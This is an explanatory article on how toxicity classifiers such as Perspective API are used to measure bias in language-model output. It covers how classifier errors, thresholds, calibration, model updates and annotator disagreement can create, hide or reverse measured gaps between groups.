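# Measuring the fairness of language models with imperfect classifiers

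## How a classifier is used to measure a language model's fairness

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including insults and stereotypes, and researchers want to know whether a model's output is worse for some social groups than for others. People can't read enough of the output to find out, so researchers usually use a second model, called a toxicity classifier, to score how likely each text is to be rude, hateful or abusive. They then compare the scores between groups. The instrument is whatever produces the measurement, which here is the classifier but can also be a panel of human raters.

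Researchers often measure a language model's fairness to judge a fairness intervention, which is a change to the model's data, training or decoding (the step at which the model picks each next word) that aims to make it treat groups more equally or harm them less. For example, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model, whose scores steer a language model's later training. An intervention that makes a model produce toxic text less often is called detoxification.

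### From prompts to a gap between groups

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, applied the method using tweets in two dialects as prompts. One was African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. The other was the English more typical of white Americans, which the paper calls White-aligned English. A language model wrote 25 continuations of each tweet, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if it scored above 0.5. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English.

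The researchers then removed from the training data every document that scored above 0.05 on Perspective, which left 22% of the documents. They trained a new model on those and repeated the measurement. Using the same classifier for both filtering and evaluation is a problem in itself. The shares fell to 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for the other dialect. By the classifier's scores, detoxification had worked in both dialects, and the gap had shrunk from 13 percentage points to 8. But the ratio between the shares had grown from 1.2 to 1.6. So even if the scores are taken at face value, whether the model became fairer depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

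Other studies put the group into the prompt. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, insert hundreds of identity terms into short templates to make openings such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", then compare the continuations across groups. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, used prompts of this kind to test whether fairness is affected by differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training text can influence a model. In an ordinary model with a billion parameters, 5.30% of continuations were toxic for prompts about Black people and 3.20% for prompts about white people, a gap of 2.10 points. In a model of the same size with differential privacy, the rates were 3.00% and 2.21%, a gap of 0.79 points. The two models come from different generations of Google's Gemma family, so privacy may not be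 the whole cause. On a second set of prompts, taken from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, fewer than one continuation in 200 passed the toxicity threshold for any model or group, which left almost nothing to compare.

### What it means for the classifier to be wrong

A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no, and either answer can be mistaken. Suppose that careful readers go through 1,000 continuations and find 50 of them toxic, and that the classifier's answers on the same texts fall out as follows (the counts are invented):

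| | Truly toxic | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it doesn't flag, here 912 out of 950, or 96%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here the remaining 4%. The classifier flags 7.8% of all texts as toxic, although only 5% are, and almost half of its flags are wrong. This happens because there are so many more harmless texts than toxic ones that even a 4% error rate among them produces 38 false flags, nearly as many as the 40 correct ones.

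To fill in such a table for a real classifier, researchers need a calibration set, which is a sample scored by both the classifier and human raters. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made a small check of this sort on Perspective in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Three of them judged 100 documents from the web and agreed with the classifier 88% of the time. On 100 texts from the language model GPT-2, agreement dropped to 80%. This drop matters because Perspective was trained on comments written by people, but fairness studies apply it to machine-written text. A single agreement figure cannot replace the table, because it combines missed insults with false alarms, and one group's texts with another's.

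The ratings in the human column are also uncertain. Welbl and colleagues collected at least three ratings for each of 300 continuations per model. Agreement among the raters was about 0.49, similar to earlier studies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In practice, "truly toxic" therefore means that most of a particular panel of raters would call the text toxic.

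### The standard metrics

Two of the most common summary figures come from Gehman and colleagues, who built a collection of 100,000 prompts for the purpose. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drew 25,000 from each of four bands of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half, so that the first half could serve as a prompt. A language model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each prompt. Let there be N prompts, let yᵢⱼ be the j-th continuation of prompt i, and let c(y) be the classifier's score for a text y. Then:

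Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ c(yᵢⱼ)

Probability of toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ c(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the first metric takes the worst score among the 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over the prompts. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation in 25 reaches the threshold; it is the figure that Welbl and colleagues computed for each dialect. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes this procedure as the standard protocol. For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues found a probability of toxicity of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic text brought the second figure down to 0.23.

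Both metrics describe the worst of several tries and go up with the number of tries, as *Aya Model* (2024) notes, so comparisons are unreliable when the number of tries differs. Gehman and colleagues got an even lower figure, 0.17, from a method that steers the model during decoding, but the method was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which by itself would tend to lower the result. More continuations also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If a model never writes anything toxic, the classifier has the 4% false positive rate from the table above, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 continuations is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 0.64. Continuations of one prompt share words and topics, so their errors probably cluster and the real figure would be lower, but a harmless model could still get an alarming score.

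A simpler measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that reach the threshold. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) list it with the other two measures in their survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*. They warn that settings such as continuation length or sampling randomness can change a bias result enough to produce contradictory conclusions.

None of these figures is about fairness until someone computes it separately for each group. Score parity makes the comparison explicit. Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, define it for dialogue systems. Let A be 1 when the context involves a given group and 0 when it does not, and let s be a scoring function with values between 0 and 1. Score parity holds if

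E[s | A = 0] = E[s | A = 1]

where E stands for the average, and the parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. With a toxicity classifier as s, parity means that text about Muslims, say, scores no higher on average than other text. If s is instead a yes or no at a threshold, the gap becomes a difference between two rates, like the 2.10 points in the study by Tenorio and colleagues. Sicilia and Alikhani handle an attribute with many values, such as religion, by measuring one gap for each group in turn. Parity does not require that toxicity be low: a model that is equally abusive about everyone satisfies it.

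### Why researchers let a machine do the scoring

With 100,000 prompts and 25 continuations each, one evaluation of one model produces 2.5 million texts, and a study of detoxification may compare a dozen models. That is too many texts for people to rate. Welbl and colleagues treat automatic scores as an inexpensive first indication and hold that human judgement must ultimately define the benefit of reducing toxicity. Human rating is also used sparingly because raters have to read abuse for hours. For their own human study, the team obtained an ethics review, gave raters training that included a module on wellbeing, and surveyed how they were coping. Raters could switch to other tasks or withdraw, and some did withdraw.

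Perspective API offered a way around all this, although Jigsaw had not built it for language models. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 to help publishers with their comment sections, and Nieman Lab (2017) reported that Jigsaw was testing it with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia. It was designed to detect rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make a reader leave a discussion. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day.

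Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, trace how the tool moved from comment sections into research. It was free and answered in about a tenth of a second. It accepted raw text, returned a single number and eventually covered 18 languages, and Google's name lent it credibility. Once RealToxicityPrompts and other benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results had a reason to use it as well. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

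| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on toxicity and hate speech detection | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement of online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Critiques of the tool itself | 18 |

In the middle three rows Perspective is the instrument, so its mistakes pass into findings about something else.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive provides a baseline for later comparison, but it can't be used to score a new model's output.

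Some researchers had stopped using Perspective earlier. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the 25 continuations but replaced Perspective with another classifier, because Jigsaw could change the underlying model without notice. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a family of classifiers trained on comment datasets that Jigsaw had released, so they largely reproduce Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), a software package for fairness testing, includes four ready-made toxicity classifiers. Two are Detoxify models, and none is Perspective. Companies also run moderation endpoints, online services that sort text into categories of harm, and OpenAI's is free to use. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy, which the user can supply.

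The last kind of replacement is the LLM judge, a large language model that labels or scores other text by following instructions in a prompt. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a judge that rates toxicity from 1 to 5 and is told to treat overtly sexual content and biased statements about protected groups as toxic. A 3 on that scale has no fixed equivalent among Perspective's scores. A replacement can therefore change both the property being measured and the units.

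### One number from two sources

With all these instruments, a difference in scores between groups can come from the language model or from the classifier. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, the classifier gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of prompts in African American English than to continuations of prompts in White-aligned English. The model may have written more abuse after the African American English prompts, or its continuations may have picked up the dialect and the classifier may have scored the dialect itself as toxic. To find out, the team had people rate 100 continuations for each model and dialect. For the original model, the average human score was 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for White-aligned English. After detoxification, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. Welbl and colleagues interpreted these ratings as showing similar toxicity in both dialects,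 and warned against relying on automatic scores alone.

The warning is reasonable, but the human ratings do not prove that the gap was an artefact. The classifier's figures of 0.72 and 0.59 are the probabilities that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If continuations were independent, roughly 5% and 3.5% of them would be toxic, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The human averages have standard errors of two to four percentage points, so a sample that small could easily miss a real difference of that size.

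Esiobu and colleagues tested self-debiasing, which suppresses words that tend to occur in biased text, on the chatbot model BlenderBot 3. They scored the output with a classifier for regard, meaning how respectfully a text treats the people it mentions. Their bias score is the percentage of groups for which the data cannot rule out an above-average rate of negative output. On the identity-term templates, self-debiasing raised this score from 79.2% to 94.8%, so by this measure it made the model less fair. Their human evaluation, however, suggested that every intervention they tried could reduce the model's bias. A measured gap can change because of the text the language model writes or the errors the classifier makes on that text, and the scores alone do not distinguish between these causes.

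## What a toxicity score measures and whether it stays the same

A classifier's score can be wrong only relative to what it was meant to measure, and toxicity is hard to define. Nobody can observe it directly, as one can count the words in a comment. Social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and social class, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social science methods to the study of fairness in computer systems.

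The method starts with a construct, the explicitly defined property that an instrument is meant to measure. Researchers then operationalise the construct by choosing something observable to stand in for it and a procedure for turning that into numbers. This step can introduce unfairness even if every number is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model used in American healthcare that picked out the patients who most needed extra care, using the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

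A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when it measures the same thing again, and valid if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. The distinction matters because, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains, an unreliable measure of bias may rest on sound thinking and need only better execution, whereas repeating an invalid measure more carefully won't help.

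Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers tend to go from a vague idea to an instrument without writing down a construct first. Their example is text that demeans social groups. A usable construct would name the groups and list what counts as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People from those groups could then object to the list without understanding any code, for instance by pointing out that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

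### Two definitions of toxicity

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Read literally, the definition requires a comment to meet both conditions.

The crowd workers who labelled the training data were given a different definition of toxicity from the one given to users. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that they rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, and also any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough, whereas the users' definition required both. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept of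 toxicity than the one described to its users.

When the annotators' instructions differ from the public definition of toxicity, a classifier can report a gap between groups without making any errors. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 texts about each of two groups, and 40 texts in each set are both rude and likely to drive readers away. Under the public definition, the rate is 4% for both groups. Suppose also that another 50 texts about the first group, but only 10 about the second, contain swearing that would drive nobody away. A classifier that followed the annotators' instructions perfectly would count these texts too, and report rates of 9% and 5%. A researcher who quoted the public definition next to those figures would be reporting an inequality that does not exist under that definition.

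The word "otherwise" suggests that whoever wrote the instructions assumed rude comments drive people away. The mismatch would matter much less if rude comments always did, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so at least some readers stay for it. Whether a comment drives people away depends on who reads it, so it is hard to score from the text alone.

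Checking a classifier against human raters can introduce another mismatch if the two judge different things. Welbl and colleagues showed their raters the prompt and the continuation together and asked whether the continuation added to the toxicity already there, whereas the classifier normally scores the continuation alone. A continuation that only matches the tone of an abusive prompt could therefore score high with the classifier and low with the raters without either being wrong. Context also affects ordinary judgements of toxicity. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, people judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the context.

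### Unfair text that isn't toxic

Researchers often use toxicity scores to answer questions about other kinds of harm. The closest of these to toxicity is hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race, whereas toxicity includes plain rudeness to anyone. A hateful argument in polite language may not be toxic in Perspective's sense, and most swearing isn't hateful. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. They also cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score against human judgements of incivility was at most 0.33, whatever the threshold. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

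Stereotyping is further from what a toxicity score measures. If a model completes "The woman worked as" with "a cleaner" and "The man worked as" with "a surgeon", neither sentence is insulting or harmful on its own. The bias appears only when the same pattern recurs over many outputs. Welbl and colleagues state that their definition of toxicity leaves out both stereotypes and biases of this statistical kind. It also leaves out unequal treatment, such as a model giving fuller medical advice to one group than to another. A model can therefore be unfair without writing anything toxic, and equal toxicity scores for two groups are evidence about only one kind of unfairness.

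Wallach and colleagues suggest a test for this sort of confusion, which they call discriminant validity. To test a measure of demeaning text, a researcher would also score the same outputs for general hostility. The two sets of scores should be related, since demeaning text is often hostile, but if they are nearly identical, the measure is probably detecting only hostility. The same test would show whether a supposed measure of hate speech detects anything more than rudeness.

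### What a score of 0.7 means

Even when toxicity is the right thing to measure, researchers disagree about how to interpret the score. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability because Jigsaw adjusted the raw scores by isotonic regression. This method fits a curve that never slopes downwards to scores and human labels, so that about 70% of texts scored 0.7 are labelled "toxic". Welbl and colleagues also call the scores calibrated, but add that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 reflects a higher estimated probability that the text is toxic, not greater severity. In a slightly different interpretation, which a GitHub user quotes from Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

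Hartmann and colleagues write that, according to Jigsaw's technical documentation, toxicity scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless, which no real collection of comments resembles. They conclude that a score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how much annotators agree.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because a classifier is always calibrated to some particular collection of texts. If Perspective's scores are probabilities for a half-toxic collection, Bayes' rule converts them for any other. Let s be the score and π the share of texts that are toxic in the new collection. Provided that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in both collections, and harmless texts do too, the probability that a text with score s is toxic is

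p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

For a score of 0.7 this gives:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Probability that a text scored 0.7 is toxic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% |

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgement. They drew 1,000 tweets from 8.93 million sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, taking 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. Five trained annotators labelled every tweet. If the scores had been probabilities for these tweets, about 500 should have been toxic, but no annotator marked more than 103. Judged by majority vote, a tweet with a score of 0.7 had a probability of roughly 0.2 of being toxic, close to what the formula gives when a tenth of texts are toxic.

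Part of that shortfall may arise because Perspective has two definitions of toxicity. Vidgen and colleagues could give their annotators only the public one, which is stricter. Still, the result is evidence against reading raw scores as probabilities outside the data on which Jigsaw calibrated them.

A successful fairness intervention changes π, the share of texts that are toxic, and therefore changes what a given score means. If detoxification cuts π from 5% to 1%, the probability that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic falls from 11% to 2%. That would help explain why Welbl and colleagues found that human raters disagreed more often with high scores after strong detoxification. It also affects expected maximum toxicity, which averages raw scores and so includes any error in their scale.

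### How the threshold changes a comparison

Most studies avoid the question by counting the texts above a threshold. But they don't agree on the threshold. Gehman and colleagues use 0.5, Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a common choice that papers often fail to report, and Vidgen and colleagues give 0.8 as Perspective's own recommendation. For a comparison between groups, the choice can decide the result. Here are invented counts for 1,000 texts about each of two groups:

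| Threshold | Texts flagged, group A | Texts flagged, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model seems to treat group A worse, and at 0.8, group B. This could happen if the model wrote many borderline remarks about group A and a few blatant insults about group B. Neither threshold is the correct one, so a study that reports only one leaves out the fact that the group treated worse depends on the threshold.

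Small samples make this worse. One candidate in the election data, Ivan Lewis, received 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Two scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.7, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplied the abuse he appeared to receive by five and changed its apparent timing. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 showed much the same pattern over time as recalibrated scores did. Fairness studies often resemble Lewis's case, since a detoxified model may produce only a handful of flagged texts per group.

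Vidgen and colleagues prefer not to use a threshold. They recalibrate the scores on a labelled sample and add up the resulting probabilities, so 50 tweets that each have a probability of 0.2 together count as about ten toxic tweets. The accuracy of the sum depends on the recalibration. Using one calibration curve for all texts also assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability of toxicity for every group, and unequal error rates would undermine that assumption.

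### Whether the same text keeps its score

An instrument has what Jacobs and Wallach call test-retest reliability if it gives the same result at different times when the thing measured hasn't changed. This is easy to check for a classifier, because a stored text doesn't change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* checked Perspective by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023. Gehman and colleagues had first scored it with Perspective before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

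Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime, and many of the changes look like improvements. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the scores for several harmless sentences about internet-connected devices fell almost as far. Scores for some prompts with compounded swearwords rose sharply, one from 0.11 to 0.89. The classifier probably became more valid, but the same changes meant that its new scores were no longer comparable with the old ones. The prompts that lost their toxic label often contained the words "black" and "white", which suggests that an update can change the gap in scores between groups as well as the overall level.

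The changes also affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark that adds language models as they appear, scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. In April 2023, about six months after HELM began, the researchers rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The fraction of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank, since a model's rank can change when another model's score does. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic.

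Rescoring mostly lowered the figures, so a researcher who scores a new method today but copies the baseline's figure from an older paper may find an improvement that is due entirely to the update. The detoxification method UDDIA had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% when the same texts were rescored a few months later. Scores for different methods changed by different amounts, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods after rescoring. The researchers recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control set's scores have changed. Benchmarks that use Perspective will not be able to do this after it closes.

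A text can also get a different score when only its language changes. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective scored German text significantly higher than text in other languages. Moderation based on these scores would have caught, on average, four times as many tweets in German as when the same tweets were translated into English. A study that used Perspective to compare a model's behaviour towards German and English speakers would therefore find a large gap even if the model wrote the same things to both.

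### Whose judgement counts as the truth

All these checks use human labels as the standard, and people disagree about toxicity. In the election study, individual annotators labeled between 12 and 103 tweets as toxic, although all of them were under 31, university-educated and European, and had trained for weeks.

Some of the disagreement between raters is related to their politics, identities and experiences. *Annotators with Attitudes (2021)* describes two online studies in which people rated posts containing anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. Compared with other participants, conservatives and people whose answers showed more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. A panel with many such raters would too often label attacks on Black people as acceptable and the way many Black people write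 as toxic, and a classifier trained on those labels would probably do the same. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), by the team behind Perspective, reports that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity.

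Developers usually combine the ratings into one standard. At least ten workers rated each comment for Perspective, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. For a public competition, Jigsaw provided the share of raters who found each comment toxic. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters found it so. Combining the ratings averages out careless answers. It also lets researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity, which both require a definite list of which texts are toxic.

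When comments are labeled by majority vote, the majority can outvote the people a comment is about. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the raters, and everyone in it finds a comment about the group toxic, but only three in ten of the other raters do. The share of raters who find it toxic is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is less than half, so the comment is labeled harmless. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make that label more certain.

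Hartmann and colleagues want the score to show how far raters agree, and want systematic differences between groups of raters carried through to the final result. Jigsaw made a start by releasing the individual ratings behind one of its datasets, but according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, it left the question of how to weight different annotators to future work. The drawbacks of the approach are that it needs more ratings per text and personal information about the raters, and that an intervention may help according to one panel but do nothing according to another.

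Some traditions in measurement require everyone to agree on what a construct means before measuring it. Others require only that researchers state which meaning they are using, which Jacobs and Wallach consider more practical for contested constructs. Under the second approach, a toxicity study can use a single standard as long as it says who the raters were. That seems too little for a claim about fairness between groups, because the groups being compared may disagree about what is toxic. It is safer to calculate the gap separately with each group's labels, and to treat it as a finding about the language model only if it appears with every set of labels.

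## How unequal errors distort a comparison between groups

Suppose a study treats the majority label from one panel of raters as the truth. The classifier will still mislabel some texts. The effect of these errors on a comparison between groups depends less on how many there are than on how they are distributed across the groups.

### From a true rate to a measured one

Let π be the share of a group's texts that are truly toxic. The classifier flags some of these, in proportion to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the harmless texts, at its false positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. A study reports the sum of the two:

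measured rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The hypothetical classifier described earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. With a true rate of 5%, the measured rate is 4% + 3.8% = 7.8%.

The same equation applies to any instrument that answers yes or no. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses it for LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a judge marks every answer correct and so reports 100% accuracy for any model. In a fairness study, the equation applies to each group separately, with that group's true rate and perhaps its own sensitivity and specificity.

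### Equal errors shrink a gap

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for comparisons between language models. The factor in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. For the invented classifier it is 0.76, so true rates of 10% and 5% are measured as 11.6% and 7.8%, and the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The worse-off group still looks worse off as long as the classifier does better than guessing, but a small study may miss the gap.

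Ratios can mislead even when the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups. In this example the true ratio is 2 and the measured ratio is 1.5. If an intervention removes nine-tenths of the toxic texts about each group, the true rates fall to 1% and 0.5%. The true ratio is still 2, but the measured rates are 4.8% and 4.4%, a ratio of 1.1. The intervention seems to have made the model treat the groups almost equally, but the measured ratio fell only because false alarms, at about 4% for both groups, now make up most of each measured rate.

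### Unequal errors can create one

Differential error is classifier error whose rate differs between the groups or models being compared. In this example, the true rate of harmful texts is 10% before an intervention and 1% after it for both group A and group B. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts about group A and 6% of harmless texts about group B.

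| | True rate, both groups | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Ratio of B to A | Share of B's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 1.4 | 60% |
| After | 1% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 2.4 | 12% |

The true toxicity rates were equal for both groups before and after the intervention, and fell by 90%. Someone who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the model had always treated group B worse, and that the intervention had helped group A more, since A's measured rate fell by 72% and B's by 50%. Reporting the difference between the groups' rates instead of the ratio wouldn't have corrected this, because the measured gap also grew slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

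The same error rates can hide a real gap or reverse it. If the true rate is 10% for group A and 5.1% for group B, the classifier reports 9.8% for both. If group B's true rate is instead 8%, the classifier reports 11.9% for B and still 9.8% for A, so the group that the model treats better appears to be treated worse.

A little algebra separates these effects. Write a bar over a quantity for its average across the two groups, and take every difference in the same direction, say B minus A. Then

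measured gap = J̄ × true gap + (1 − π̄) × difference in false positive rates + π̄ × difference in sensitivities

The first term is attenuation. The other two are zero when errors are equal across groups, and only these two terms can produce a gap between equal groups or change which group looks worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of comparisons, including the one it studies, whether online comments become more toxic deeper in a chain of replies.

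### Why rare toxicity makes this worse

The weights in the last equation depend on how common toxicity is. When 1% of texts are toxic, a difference of one percentage point in false positive rates adds 0.99 points to the measured gap, which is nearly as large as the true rate. The same difference in sensitivities adds 0.01 points. As toxicity approaches zero, each group's measured rate approaches its false positive rate, and the ratio in the example approaches 6% divided by 2%, or 3.

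Successful detoxification therefore brings a comparison closer to the point where false positives determine the result. Even if text in both dialects were equally toxic, unequal false positive rates could produce a rise in the ratio between dialects like the one Welbl and colleagues measured after filtering.

Toxic text is also rarer in ordinary use than in the datasets researchers usually test classifiers on. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used annotators to label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, 12% of the invented classifier's flags would be correct.

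The real classifiers also did poorly. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how often flags are correct as the threshold drops and the classifier catches more of the hate speech. It averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. It fell partly because hate speech is rarer in the random tweets, and partly because the classifiers gave high scores to texts that are offensive but not hateful. Such texts made up about a third of the 50 tweets that scored highest in each language or country.

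### Why high accuracy gives no protection

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly. In the example with groups A and B, average accuracy across the groups rises from 94.4% before the intervention to 95.8% after, even though the false gap grows. This happens because most texts are harmless and the classifier labels most of those correctly. When 1% of texts are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

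In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a toxicity classifier that was 94.2% accurate on a set of tweets. It wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, and 64.7% of harmless tweets containing swear words. Its F1 score on tweets with swear words was still 97%, because most of them were toxic.

Errors like these can produce false findings. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression predicting toxicity from identity disclosure and the number of likes, likes had a small negative effect when Perspective supplied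 the labels but no detectable effect when humans did. The paper also reviewed 48 studies that used similar text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, such as the share of its flags that were right, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% broke a safety policy. The judge with 85% accuracy had a Youden's J of 0.61, while the judge with 90% accuracy had a J of 0.49, so the less accurate judge would preserve more of a true gap. This rule is better than picking the most accurate judge, but it addresses only attenuation. They state that it assumes a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model being compared.

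That assumption can fail badly. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, its Youden's J was 0.38 on answers from one language model and 0.09 on answers from another. An intervention also changes the model, so its output may become easier or harder to classify. The example with groups A and B left out this effect because it kept the error rates fixed.

High agreement with human raters doesn't prevent this distortion either. Yue and Vance compared two language models on a sample of about 60,000 news comments, with each model set to flag as many comments as human raters had. Claude Haiku's labels matched the raters' better than Gemma's did (agreement of 0.31 against 0.26, after allowing for chance). Yet toxicity rose with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, while it fell in Gemma's and the raters'. Yue and Vance also prove that even a model with an agreement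 of 0.9 could show a steep rise or a steep fall, depending on which comments its remaining errors affect.

### When the classifier misses the harm

A classifier can also miss abuse of one group more often than abuse of another. Suppose 2% of a model's texts about group A and 4% of its texts about group B are abusive, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 2% for both. If it catches 80% of the abuse of group A but only 30% of the abuse of group B, it flags 3.6% of the texts about group A and 3.1% of those about group B. Group B then appears to receive slightly less abuse than group A, although the true rate is twice as high.

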